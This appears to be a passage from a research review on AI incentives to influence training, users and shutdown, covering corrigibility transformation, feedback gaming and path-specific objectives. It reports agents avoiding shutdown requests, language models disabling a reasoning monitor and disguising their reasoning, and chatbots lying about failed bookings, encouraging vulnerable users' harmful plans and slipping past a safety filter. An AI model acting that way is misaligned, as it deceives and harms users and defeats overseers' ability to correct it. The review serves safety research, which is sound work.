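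The theorem does not establish that these numbers are small, so the safety claim rests on a separate argument. According to that argument, serious harm would take many coordinated errors that get past the guardrail. A predictor is unlikely to make such errors by chance, and training contains no signal that favours them. The same argument is used to answer the objection that training could produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own, since that predictor would also have to make these coordinated errors.

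The drawback is that the predictor cannot learn to achieve goals by trial and error. Developers who want it to act have to put the goals and decisions in separate code, and the argument does not cover whether such agents are safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest predictor would still be useful for forecasting, for science and as a check on other systems. They have specified what converting text into claims must achieve but have not built an algorithm to do it.

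### Making it pay to accept updates

A chatbot with no reason to influence its later training might still interfere with it by accident. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) aims to give agents a reason to accept updates without giving them a reason to seek updates out. An agent is *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes that its developers make through approved channels.

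Simple rewards and penalties do not remove an agent's incentive to influence whether it receives shutdown requests. In Hudson's example, an agent's route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it makes a detour to push the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more.

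Hudson's transformation changes the goal in three steps:

1. The designers give the agent the ability to refuse updates at no cost. Every action $a$ now comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses any update, and $a_1$, which accepts it.
2. The agent estimates $Q_G(s, a_0)$, the total it would earn under its original goal $G$ if it took the action and refused the update.
3. It receives this amount for either version, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting, and counts no later rewards: $R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{I}(i = 1)$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ equals 1 for the accepting version and 0 otherwise.

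The reward arrives when the agent chooses an action, before it carries the action out, so nothing the action changes can affect it.

Some invented numbers show the effect, with a bonus of 1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 4 | 11 |
| Push the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
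| Push the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

If the agent could not refuse, pushing the button would be its best option under the original goal, 9 against 4. When it can refuse freely, going out of its way to push the button wastes time. The transformed goal then rewards the agent as if it had refused, with a slightly higher reward for accepting.

The transformation removes the arrow from the update to the agent's score, but keeps the arrows from the agent's actions to the update and from the update to the agent's later parameters. It implies a fixed-state baseline, in which the agent keeps its present goal. If the assistant could refuse retraining on users' ratings, a strict version with a transformed goal would answer plainly, while a lenient version would accept every update and keep flattering users until an update made it strict.

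Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal performs as well as one with the original goal until the first update request, provided the rest of the world treats the two agents alike. The proof applies to goals that do not include preserving the goal itself. The agent makes its own long-term predictions, so the method does not depend on an overseer's foresight as MONA does, but it lacks MONA's protection against plans the overseer cannot understand.

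#### Shutdown tiles, fruit and a monitor

Hudson trained small neural networks in a version of the shutdown grid, with 64 runs per method. With both shutdown tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted an approved shutdown request in 89% of runs. This was close to the maximum, because the tile sent a request only 90% of the time. Standard agents accepted in 6% of runs, and agents with a large reward for accepting shutdown accepted in 9%. Agents that could not refuse often pushed the button instead.

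In a second grid, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was plentiful, agents accepted an update in 96% of episodes with a large reward for updates and in 98% with the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the figures were 74% and 95%.

The third test used three language models and changed only their prompts. Hudson gave them programming problems that they could pass only by cheating and told them to cheat. The prompts also said that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal.

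That drop is weak evidence for the transformation, because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. The fall in the models' attempts to disguise their reasoning, from 17% to 0.1%, is better evidence, although nearly all of those attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. Hudson suggests that training on the transformed goal would make the behaviour more robust, but has not tested this on language models yet.

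The method also gives an agent no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so has no downside for the agent, so developers need to make interference at least slightly disadvantageous. An agent may also do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or prevent one as a side effect of something else. Hudson suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour to deal with this. Corrigibility also makes an agent easier to use for selfish ends, so developers would have to control who can use the approved channels.

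## Experiments on learners that can change their own data

A diagram can show what an optimal agent would gain by influencing its own data, but training may not produce an optimal agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied which training algorithms lead a learner to change its own data when it could do better by doing so.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Some systems are built to cause such a shift. For example, a device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts. But the recommender's designers probably wanted it to predict its users better without changing them.

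Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by saying a learner has an incentive:

- The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* it if the learner actually behaves that way.

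Suppose a recommender would score better if its hard-to-predict users left. It then has an incentive to drive them away. If training scores each prediction separately, the recommender gets no credit for the departures, and the incentive stays hidden. A different training method might reveal the incentive, but the recommender might still not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away is too difficult.

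An instrumental control incentive (ICI) concerns what an optimal agent gains by influencing a variable, so a developer who finds one still doesn't know whether training will reveal it to the learner. Good behaviour doesn't settle much either, because the incentive might be absent, hidden, or too hard for that learner to exploit. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed.

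### Two tests for short-sighted learners

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round and loses points for its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and lowers it in the next round by the first number's variance. If that variance is more than 0.25, the prediction reduces the total expected error over the two rounds.

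The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did in the previous round:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent 1/2 more in the present round and lowers its reward in the next by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent gives up present reward to improve its own later situation, as the assistant in the worked example does when it flatters.

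Because the objective includes no rewards after the present one, the diagram permits no instrumental control incentive on the next round. Consistent with this, ordinary learners almost always passed both tests.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learners automatically. It trains many learners side by side and, after a set interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward function stays the same, and each learner still maximises only its present reward between selections. Yet with large populations the learners often failed both tests, because a large population was more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy. Short intervals also made failure more common, because selection happened more often.

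### Why the short-sighted learners cooperated

One cause of the cooperation is that selection works over a longer period than the learning it acts on. Selection compares the learners after their earlier actions have affected them, and by then the cooperative ones are better off. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained the agent to maximise its total reward over an interval. The agent cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

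Commercial chatbots go through a similar selection. OpenAI, for example, tested the GPT-4o update on a small number of users before launch. If a candidate model's early replies make its test users easier to please, its later ratings will be higher and the comparison will favour it, even if training scored every reply separately. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a developer who checks only the training objective would not notice it.

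Population-based training produced some cooperation even when selection took place after every round, so a longer period between selections can't be the only cause. The other cause is a correlation between an agent's present policy and its present situation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is probably in the better row of the table.

An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows how selection can exploit this. Five agents all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and selection copies it over one of the others. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, while the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated. But in the round after that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators still earn 0. Selection then replaces the defectors within a few rounds.

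Q-learning can fail the test in a similar way without any selection. The Q-learner in this experiment gave no weight to future rewards. It estimated the average reward for each action and took the better one, except in one round in ten, when it chose at random. If its previous action had been equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would have been 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would have learned to defect. But the learner usually repeated its previous action. Most of its defections therefore followed defections, which pulled the estimate for defecting towards −1/2, and most of its cooperation followed cooperation, which pulled the estimate for cooperating towards 0.

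In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues present in the main paper, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, it did so in ten. In these runs, they had given the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without that start, it always learned to defect. So the result shows that the failure can happen and persist, but gives no reason to think it is common.

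The second cause is hard to represent in a causal influence diagram, which models an agent as weighing only what its action would cause. The present action cannot cause the previous one, but a Q-learner that estimates rewards by averaging its past experience doesn't separate causes from correlations. A diagram of its stated objective therefore gives the wrong prediction.

### Moving learners between environments

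Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, removes the benefit of investing in the future. It trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves a better situation for the next learner, so the cooperator looks worse by comparison at selection. If there are more copies than steps between selections, selection compares the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has influenced.

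This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All 30 Q-learning runs passed.

With context swapping, actions still change the environments, and later learners benefit or suffer from the changes. The method only stops the learner that made a change from collecting the reward. For chatbots, a developer might train several models at once and rotate users among them. But the method assumes that the copies don't affect one another. Users talk to other users, and a rotated user would bring habits from the previous chatbot.

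### A simulated news recommender

The two tests are good at detecting incentives because the behaviour lowers the learner's immediate performance, so there is little reason for it apart from the later benefit. Incentives are harder to detect in a realistic system, where a recommender may change its users simply by recommending things to them.

Krueger and colleagues built a simulation of this with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such users visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each type of article $y$. When the recommender puts article type $\hat{y}$ at the top of the page, two things change:

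$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat{y}}, \qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + 0.003.$$

The simulation then rescales the user's interests so that they don't all grow without limit. The first rule represents people returning to a service that shows them what they like. The second represents the finding that mere exposure to a story makes people more inclined to believe it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

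Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With this training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

The drift alone is not evidence of an incentive, since the second rule guarantees it. A recommender that accurately predicts what someone likes will also keep showing it and so strengthen the preference, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those under population-based training caused more drift than the others, which suggests that selection was favouring recommenders for changing their users. Below 60%, they caused less. The overall pattern appeared only when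 the mix of users started out roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here. The copies of the environment became less alike as their users changed, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next. Without population-based training, swapping mostly hindered learning.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) combined a similar simulation with causal influence diagrams. A standard Q-learning algorithm learned to recommend media in ways that shifted its simulated users' preferences. This is less surprising than Krueger and colleagues' result because standard Q-learning gives weight to later rewards, which made the incentive to shift preferences apparent.

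### The same recommender with path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues reran this simulation in 2022 to compare their three baselines for path-specific objectives (PSOs). They used ten user types, ten article types and 20 copies of the environment, and trained for 2,000 steps with selection every ten steps. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may reasonably win loyal users by being good.

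They applied the PSO only to the score that decided which recommenders to copy. Krueger and colleagues had found the problem in this selection step. The score now used default interests instead of the interests a recommender had created, so creating interests no longer helped a recommender get copied. Between selections, the recommenders kept learning from clicks as before.

All three baselines slowed the drift in interests and added little training time. Accuracy was about the same as without a PSO, and loyalty changed as fast as before, as intended.

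The rerun also helps explain why context swapping had failed. Swapping at first slowed learning, and the drift with it, but moving between environments later made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift. Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted form of the policy baseline with two defects. Because the learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge, whereas a proper baseline would restart from the actual situation before each decision.

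Farquhar and colleagues also tested a recommender that chose articles at random and learned nothing. Its users' interests drifted too. The simulated users are therefore unstable, meaning that their interests change even when nothing aims to change them. The difference between the ordinary and PSO curves measures the selection incentive's contribution, but the drift that remains under a PSO is not a sign that some incentive has survived.

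These experiments are several years old and used very small networks. No one seems to have published a rerun of the two tests with the methods developers use to train language models. Researchers have since mostly studied the more practical question of what a chatbot learns from users' ratings.

### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training. They trained it in four settings:

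- In *therapy-talk*, a user discusses a problem such as drinking or gambling and wants encouragement to continue.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- In *action-advice*, a user is wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In *political-questions*, a user asks about a political topic in a way that suggests their own opinion.

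A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. For each type of problem within a setting, each round of training sampled 160 conversations, labeled the top-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and updated the chatbot on these labels. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations, which completed a small-scale version of the loop from replies to ratings to parameters.

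Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed almost none outside action-advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid detection. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

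#### Picking out the susceptible users

Realistically, not everyone would reward harmful replies, so Williams and colleagues made most users in the therapy-talk experiment give sensible ratings. They call the rest *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. A short profile described each gameable user as easily led and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

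The profiles may seem to make it too obvious which users are gameable, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and learned it faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible had made the model more careful at first. They also removed every difference from the start of the conversation, so that the chatbot could identify gameable users only by talking to them. It was then harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, whom it had often mistaken for gameable.

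In a blog post of the same title, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If that is right, a service with very many users could supply enough gameable examples even if they were a tiny share of the total.

The comparison between red and blue users is the best evidence here that the chatbot adapted to ratings and wasn't just generally damaged by training. The two groups had the same kinds of problems and differed mainly in how they rated replies, and the chatbot's behaviour followed the ratings. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents uses similar evidence, namely whether a policy responds when its actions have different consequences.

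But the chatbot adapted to ratings of the same conversation. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and a reply got no credit for its effect on the next version of the chatbot. In the diagram, the experiment therefore shows training exploiting the path from the reply to the user's feedback. It does not test for an incentive on the later parameters, even though the ratings change them. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the chatbot takes advantage of users' existing standards without lastingly changing them.

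Action-advice comes closer to influence over later feedback. If the user tries the harmful activity, the simulation gives them a good experience and they rate the next reply more highly, so the chatbot can gain by getting them to try it. The chatbot learned to leave out the activity's drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this reward for bad advice is unrealistic. They found no significant increase in harm in conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable at that length, so the chatbot may have had the incentive without learning to act on it.

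The chatbots' reasoning traces also don't establish what the chatbots were trying to do. The traces nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the user's profile said thousands of doctors were certain that taking methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Sometimes a trace openly described exploiting the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

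#### What the safeguards did

The researchers first mixed standard safety data into the training. Even at 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk. It did improve the chatbot's score on a published sycophancy test, so a developer relying on that test would have concluded that the safeguard was working. Models trained without the safety data often scored about the same as before training, particularly if only a few users were gameable, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

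They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This helped in some settings, but it failed in two different ways:

- In therapy-talk, the filter recognised the harmful replies and eventually removed almost every conversation with a gameable user's approval behind it, yet the chatbot kept getting worse. It seems to have learned from the replies that passed the filter. Among these, the slightly more indulgent ones got higher ratings, and the chatbot extended the pattern.
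- In booking-assistance, the filter caught the lies about successful bookings, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter usually let this through.

Filtering removes particular examples but leaves the path from ratings to parameters in place. As long as the remaining ratings favour a slightly worse reply over a slightly better one, training can amplify that preference.

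### Which models learn to exploit users

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies to gameable users became than its replies to the others, and correlated this gap with the model's size and general ability:

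| Setting | Correlation with size | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action-advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk and more in the other two settings. This difference is odd because therapy-talk and action-advice are so similar, and Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step to explain it. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop exploitation from rising with model size. The results came close to those of therapy-talk only after the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the two groups of users no longer differed in writing style. The larger models seem to have been better both at responding to an explicit warning and at noticing from a user's tone that the user wanted approval.

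In therapy-talk, the protection came more from safety training than from model size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The models' behaviour before the experiment predicted the results poorly. Three of the Qwen models began with no gap and ended up far apart. Most of the seven safety benchmarks didn't predict the results either, although a sycophancy benchmark predicted those in action-advice.

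In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the ratings contain the incentive throughout, but changing the model or a few lines of the prompt can determine whether the learner pursues it. The training algorithm may also matter. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a pool of 160, so a harmful reply that the model rarely gave could still enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares five replies to the same prompt and is more likely to reinforce what the model already tends to say. They suggest this lets earlier safety training act as a buffer.

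The ratings also left room for harmless ways to score well. In therapy-talk and action-advice, for instance, replies that asked the user a question tended to get higher ratings. A model that doesn't exploit anyone may therefore have learned to earn approval another way, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if approval were harder to get. The raters were again language models, and a second model often disagreed with their ratings.

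### Ratings from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to win "Love Reactions" from its users. Users had often given these to messages that said goodbye affectionately, and the chatbot began to say goodbye more. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies before this training, 2.0% after moderate optimisation and 2.8% after aggressive optimisation, when some replies repeated it over and over. Training on real approval went wrong here, but the chatbot had only copied a feature of popular messages, and nothing suggests that it was changing its users.

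*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people reward harmful replies. The study used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

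So something like Williams and colleagues' gameable users exists outside simulations, although the figures can't be compared directly with their 2% because it counts people, not conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why. The people leaving ratings may have changed, or may have come to trust the assistant more. Nor can anyone tell from these data whether training on ratings played any part.

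If the problem is that people rate a reply before they know how it will turn out, one remedy is to show them the outcome first. *RLHS* (2025) trains a model on ratings from evaluators who have seen a simulation of what happens after the advice. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, users were better off than with training on immediate ratings, and they remained satisfied. An evaluator who knew that no ticket had been booked would presumably not reward the booking assistant's lie. But ratings given in hindsight, like long-term satisfaction, are less useful when a chatbot has changed what its users want.

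## Why influence can remain after the incentive is removed

A path-specific objective (PSO) changes only how a developer scores an agent's actions, so an agent can keep influencing something even when it has no incentive to do so.

### Harm without aiming at it

In the worked example, the developer's immediate scoring favoured the plain reply, 1.0 to 0.8. Suppose the scoring is slightly off, so that a plain reply earns 0.8 and a flattering one 1.0. If the default is a plain reply, the path-specific objective (PSO) assumes a strict successor whichever reply the assistant gives, and adds 0.5 to both. The flattering reply then scores 1.5 and the plain one 1.3, so the assistant flatters, the user gives a high rating, and the next version is lenient. There is no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the later parameters, but they end up the same as if there had been one.

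Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that a PSO makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour that does not aim to influence it is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where making programmers type "Delete my_repo" before they delete their work prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, while a secret password helps prevent both. PSOs suit variables like the first system, which are unlikely to be harmed by accident but easy to harm deliberately.

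A single example can show that a variable is unstable. In the simulated news service, for instance, users' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random. Stability is much harder to prove. By definition, some behaviour can easily harm a delicate variable, and an agent might behave that way while pursuing something else. A proof can't cover every possible behaviour, so the developer needs evidence about what this particular agent is likely to do.

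Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for a reward function that engineers can isolate, or for political views, which already face pressure from many directions. But they also describe how political views could be unstable. The content that most interests a user, given their existing beliefs, might also radicalise them, in which case a recommender that only tried to be interesting would radicalise people.

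A chatbot's later parameters don't fit either of the reassuring cases, because the developer built the training pipeline so that ratings would change the parameters, and every reply that enters the training data can change them. Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if replies chosen for other reasons don't change the parameters in a harmful direction, and in the example above they do.

#### Impact incentives

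Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover influence of both kinds, whether it helps the agent or is a side effect. The definition compares a variable $W$ under an optimal policy $\pi$ with the same variable under a baseline policy $\pi'$, using some measure of distance $\delta$. In essence, there is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

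for a chosen threshold $c > 0$. In the original recommender example, the PSO still favoured political posts, which gave half the users strong opinions. If the baseline is apolitical posts and the distance is the difference in opinion, the expected distance is 0.5.

A graph permits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and some utility are both downstream of the decision. The proof is short:

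1. If $W$ is not downstream of the decision, it has the same value under every policy, so the distance is zero.
2. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself.
3. If both are downstream, let each copy the agent's choice of 0 or 1. The optimal policy chooses 1, and a baseline that chooses 0 gives $W$ a different value.

The test for an ICI is stricter, because it needs a path that runs through $W$ on its way to a utility. The difference matters for the chatbot's later parameters, $\Theta_2$:

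| What the developer does | Graph permits an ICI on $\Theta_2$? | Graph permits an impact incentive on $\Theta_2$? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Ends the objective at the first reward | No | Yes |
| Uses a PSO that cuts the path to $\Theta_2$ | No | Yes |
| Leaves the conversation out of training | No | No |

Only the last change stops the reply from affecting the real parameters, and it also stops the developer from learning anything from the conversation.

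The impact test is useful for ruling things out, but a positive result means little. Almost anything downstream of a useful decision passes it, including what a user learns from a helpful reply. The result also depends on the baseline, so an assistant that always flatters users has no impact relative to a baseline policy that does the same.

The best reply to the argument from side effects is that an agent without the incentive will not make sacrifices to bring about the influence. A reader illustrated this in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of rewarding a recommender as though users' opinions had not changed. In the example, a site suggests up to five posts in a row, and a user leaves after the first one they don't click on. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first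 panda post, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

The same reader conceded that this doesn't help if every available post changes people's opinions. In that case the designers may want to add an impact penalty, although it would create an incentive to control the variable. Carey points out that the penalty can compare the overall distribution of opinions under the two policies, which experiments can measure, rather than rely on how each person would have turned out. But that comparison misses changes that cancel out, such as half the users swapping opinions with the other half.

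### When another variable carries the same information

Armstrong and Gorman argue that cutting a variable out of an objective may not achieve even its own aim. In their example, an algorithm chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game, and its score is the money the player then spends. It can raise its score by choosing a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that the new player loses, blames the weapon and buys one.

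The designers want to remove the algorithm's incentive to distort how players rank the weapons, so they score it on what the player would have bought with their original ranking, everything else being equal. Armstrong and Gorman object that "everything else" includes whatever the player learned from the match.

In the version that works, the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Both opponents teach the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the ranking. The calculation restores the original ranking and so predicts that the player will buy the cheap longsword in either case, which means the algorithm gains nothing from the flashy opponent.

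Now replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Players who lose to a mace come to overrate maces, but they also start to learn how to use one. With invented prices of 10 for the longsword and 30 for the mace, the possibilities are:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Weapons equal | 10 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace better | 30 |
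| Mace | Mace skills | Weapons equal | Never observed |

The designers' score for the mace opponent depends on the last row, which describes a situation that never occurs. Two models can both fit the data perfectly and fill in that row differently. If a model has learned that rankings determine purchases, it will fill in 10, and the method will work. If it has learned that skills determine purchases, it will fill in 30, and the algorithm will push the mace as before.

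Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem to be common. An action that manipulates people usually leaves other traces, and those traces correlate with high spending in the data. Restoring the original ranking may weaken the correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear. More data can help, but the few players who fit the last row may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm might then choose every player's opponents based on this artist's buying habits.

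The assistant in the worked example has the same problem. In the developer's logs, every flattered user later meets a lenient version, which earns 1.0, and every other user meets a strict version, which earns 0.5. The logs contain no case of a flattered user meeting a strict version. A model that attributes the higher reward to the flattered user will predict 1.0 for that case instead of the true 0.5. The PSO then gives flattery $0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8$ and a plain reply 1.5, the same totals as without the PSO.

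The team that had defined control incentives agreed in a comment that a variable without one can still be influenced, particularly if it is statistically dependent on utility. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to separate an agent's subgoals from its side effects. The response was that the problem is worse than a side effect, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. This seems right in the mace example. A side effect is a by-product of something else the agent gains, whereas the algorithm chooses the mace because its model attributes sales to skills when distorted rankings produced them.

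The reader with the panda example suggested holding the player's skills at their original values too. The algorithm could then gain nothing by changing skills or rankings. But each time the designers fix another variable like this, they also remove legitimate reasons for choosing an opponent. The same reader said that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to weaken the algorithm.

A chatbot developer has a better remedy, because it can supply the missing case by running an experiment that pairs flattered users with a strict version of the chatbot. The game company can't do the equivalent, since it can't give a player mace skills without the experience that distorts the ranking. So the argument from correlation is stronger against PSOs that protect people's opinions than against those that protect a model's parameters, at least while users differ only in how the assistant treated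 them.

### A diagram with a missing arrow

The frozen preference model was supposed to stop a recommender from gaining by changing people's opinions, and Everitt and colleagues concluded that it left no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on those opinions. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later found that this conclusion depends on where the model came from.

They use these variables:

- $H_1$ is the user's original opinion, and $M$ is a model of it.
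- $D$ is the content the recommender chooses after observing $M$.
- $H_2$ is the user's opinion after seeing the content.
- $U$ is the number of clicks predicted from $D$ and $M$.

The graph of these variables has an arrow from $D$ to $H_2$ but none from $H_2$ to $U$. Kenton and colleagues then add the mechanism variables. If the designers trained the click predictor on past users, those users' opinions were changing as they used the service, and the changes affected what they clicked on. The predictor has learned the results. This creates the path

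$$\tilde{H}_2 \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}.$$

The way content changes people ($\tilde{H}_2$) affects how the predictor turns content into predicted clicks ($\tilde{U}$), which affects the policy that training produces ($\tilde{D}$).

Suppose the earlier recommender example had different numbers. Apolitical posts get 5 clicks from every user. Political posts get 8 clicks from impressionable users, whose opinions they strengthen, and 4 from everyone else. Half of all users are impressionable, so political posts average 6 clicks in the logs. The designers train a predictor on these logs and freeze it, and the recommender shows political posts because their predicted clicks are higher. If nobody had been impressionable, political posts would have averaged 4 clicks, and the recommender would have shown apolitical posts. Its policy therefore depends on how posts change people, even though the changed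 opinions of its present users never affect its score.

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a system that adapts this way is influencing people in a goal-directed way. They think Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different procedure, which predicts clicks from the user's original opinion and ignores any later change to it. Political posts would then score 4 and apolitical posts 5, so the recommender would show the apolitical ones. But both procedures have the same causal influence diagram, so readers can't tell from it which one the designers used.

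To repair this, they propose treating the graphical test for incentives as reliable only if no mechanism other than an agent's decision rule has incoming arrows. Everitt and colleagues accept a similar condition, that no other mechanism adapts to the change the analyst is considering.

This condition is hard to meet for systems that train on people's reactions. A reward model learns from ratings, so its mechanism depends on how people rate, and earlier replies may have changed how they rate. Researchers often assume that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent of one another, but Kenton and colleagues suggest that data generated by reinforcement learning agents during training is a likely exception.

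An analyst who finds such an arrow can redraw the diagram. Kenton and colleagues show how with an actor-critic system, which raises the same problem as the Q-learner. One component, the actor, picks actions using reward predictions from another, the critic. A diagram with the actor as the only agent therefore doesn't show the incentive to influence the world. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply to it. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and ends at the actual reward does show the incentive. Likewise, a diagram of the recommender that ended at the clicks in the logs would show a path through users' changed opinions.

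Designers can also change the predictor. Carey and colleagues suggested training it on users who had each seen only one post, or assuming that posts don't affect one another's clicks. The reader who commented on Armstrong and Gorman's post thought this assumption would be false in practice. He or she thought the single-post method would work but leave far less data.

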